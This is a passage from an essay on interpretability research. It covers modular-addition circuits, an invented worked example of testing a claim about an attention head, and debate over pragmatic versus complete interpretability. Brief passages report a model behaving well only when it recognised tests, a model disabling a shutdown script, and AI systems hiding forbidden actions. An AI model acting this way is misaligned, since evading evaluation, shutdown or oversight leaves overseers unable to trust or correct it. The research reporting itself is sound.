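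$$\sum_k \left|\cos \frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor depends on the difference between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 1 and 10 + 4 both equal 2. With $k = 1$, the factor is 1 for the first sum and 0 for the second, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other and average to the centre of the circle. A Pizza network must use other frequencies for such pairs, while a Clock network's output has the same confidence for both sums.

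Plotting the number vectors shows a circle in both Clock and Pizza networks, so a circle is not enough to confirm the Clock. The two differ in whether the scores change when $a - b$ changes and $a + b$ stays the same. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza particularly in networks with constant attention weights, and found that some networks combined several algorithms. These results do not refute the analysis of the original network, but they show that a mechanism verified in one network may not carry over to another with the same task and nearly the same design.

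*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) has since argued that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. So whether two networks share a mechanism also depends on how much detail the description includes.

### Assessing "this head handles dates"

This example, including the results in the table, is invented to show how these standards apply to an ordinary claim. A researcher gives a language model prompts such as "The museum opened in 1874. The year it opened was" and notices a head whose heat map shows strong attention from the last word to "1874". The researcher writes that this head handles dates. The table's last two columns give the rung of Huang's ladder reached by the original claim and by a rival claim that emerges during the example, in that order.

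| Test | Invented result | "Handles dates" | "Copies the requested number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps at 1,000 places in varied text, sampled from the head's whole active range | 450 dates, 400 other numbers, 150 neither | Correlation | Correlation |
| Probe on the head's output, new prompts | Right year 92% of the time (11% with random weights), right price 90% | Decodability | Decodability |
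| Mean ablation, new prompts | Log-probability of the right year falls by 1.10, and by at most 0.35 for any of 199 other heads | Intervention effect | Intervention effect |
| The same ablation on tasks of matched difficulty | Falls of 1.04 for prices, 0.97 for page numbers, 0.12 for people's names, 0.09 for months | Intervention effect | Specific causal contribution |
| Head's output replaced with its output for another number | Model gives that other number in 332 of 400 prompts (at most 12 for any other head) | – | Specific causal contribution |
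| Head's query replaced with one from a different question | Model gives the number that the new question asks for in 312 of 400 prompts | – | Mechanistic role |

The heat maps cast doubt on the label, since fewer than half of the places where the head is active involve dates. But the ablation result is solid. A fall of 1.10 cuts the probability of the right year to about a third of its original value, and none of the 199 other heads has nearly as large an effect, which gives a *p*-value of 1/200, or 0.005. A paper that stopped here could correctly report that the head is important for dates.

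Results on the matched tasks contradict the claim that the head specifically handles dates. Ablating it harms the model's performance on prices nearly as much as on years, and barely affects performance on months, although "March" is as much a date as "1874". The date claim needs no further testing. The results suggest instead that the head copies numbers written in digits.

Two versions of the new claim would explain all the results so far. The head might copy the number that correctly completes the prompt, or it might copy the most recent number. These versions predict different results when a prompt contains two numbers, such as "The museum opened in 1874 with 352 paintings. The year it opened was". If the head copied the most recent number, it would promote 352 rather than 1874. The last test in the table uses 400 prompts of this kind. It replaces the head's query with one from a prompt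 that ends "The number of paintings was" and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The answer usually switches from 1874 to 352, as expected if the query determines which number the head copies.

The researcher then tries new kinds of input. Suppose that the swaps work in 80% of Spanish prompts but in only 14% of prompts that spell the numbers out in words. The researcher would conclude that in this model, when a prompt contains numbers in digits, the head finds the one that the question asks for and copies it to the end. This doesn't explain how the model handles spelled-out numbers such as "eighteen seventy-four", or the 17% of swaps that failed, perhaps because other heads also supply the original number. The new claim is narrower than the first in some ways and wider in others, and it lets the researcher predict much more.

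### Whether full mechanisms are worth seeking

All this work concerns one head and one kind of prompt. A large model has thousands of heads and far more neurons, and researchers disagree about whether to aim to explain a whole model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from the aim of complete reverse-engineering over the previous year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that this aim still seems far out of reach. Their reasons include superposition across layers, self-repair, the persistent errors of learned dictionaries, and the complexity of models that write long chains of reasoning and use tools. They also see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough for the most capable systems. In his introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Nanda, Wiblin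 reports that Nanda, previously one of the field's leading optimists, thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead.

The team proposes to judge research by measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. In their main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, so they got this result without anything close to a full mechanism. The team also explained why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, without looking inside the model. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and it always complied once the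 prompt made this clear.

These successes do not remove the need for the tests described above. Nanda, Engels and colleagues identify the central difficulty with the first example, which is verifying that the behaviour changed because the model stopped recognising tests and not because of a side effect of the intervention. This is a question of specificity. They also accept correct predictions about new prompts or interventions as a suitable task, so their standard for an explanation is close to the one for mechanisms. They reject completeness as a goal, and reconstruction error as a measure of progress towards it.

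Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), over the past year it has turned to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less. Another is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. The team still does basic research, but now describes models at several levels of abstraction.

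Critics of this turn worry that the new measures reward practical success whether or not it produces understanding. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that interpretability methods now have to compete on practical tasks with simpler methods that never look inside the model, so the work that survives is whatever wins. A commenter on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects that nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, least of all within ten years. DeepMind's team says that this may be right and that its own members disagree about it, and it wants some of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven work. The team's claim is about where one more researcher would do the most good.

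Others still think the ambitious goal is realistic. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that circuits are becoming simpler and more faithful. Cammarata bases his case on neurons, most of which he thinks can be described. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, he now thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share. But in the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates researchers' understanding of the best models at less than 0.01%.

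Hilton's figure doesn't rest on an agreed method of measurement, but it fits the difference between describing parts and explaining how they work together. If Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers would have good names for most of the variables in a large model. They would still have to show how the model combines them, as Nanda and colleagues did for a network with one layer and one task.
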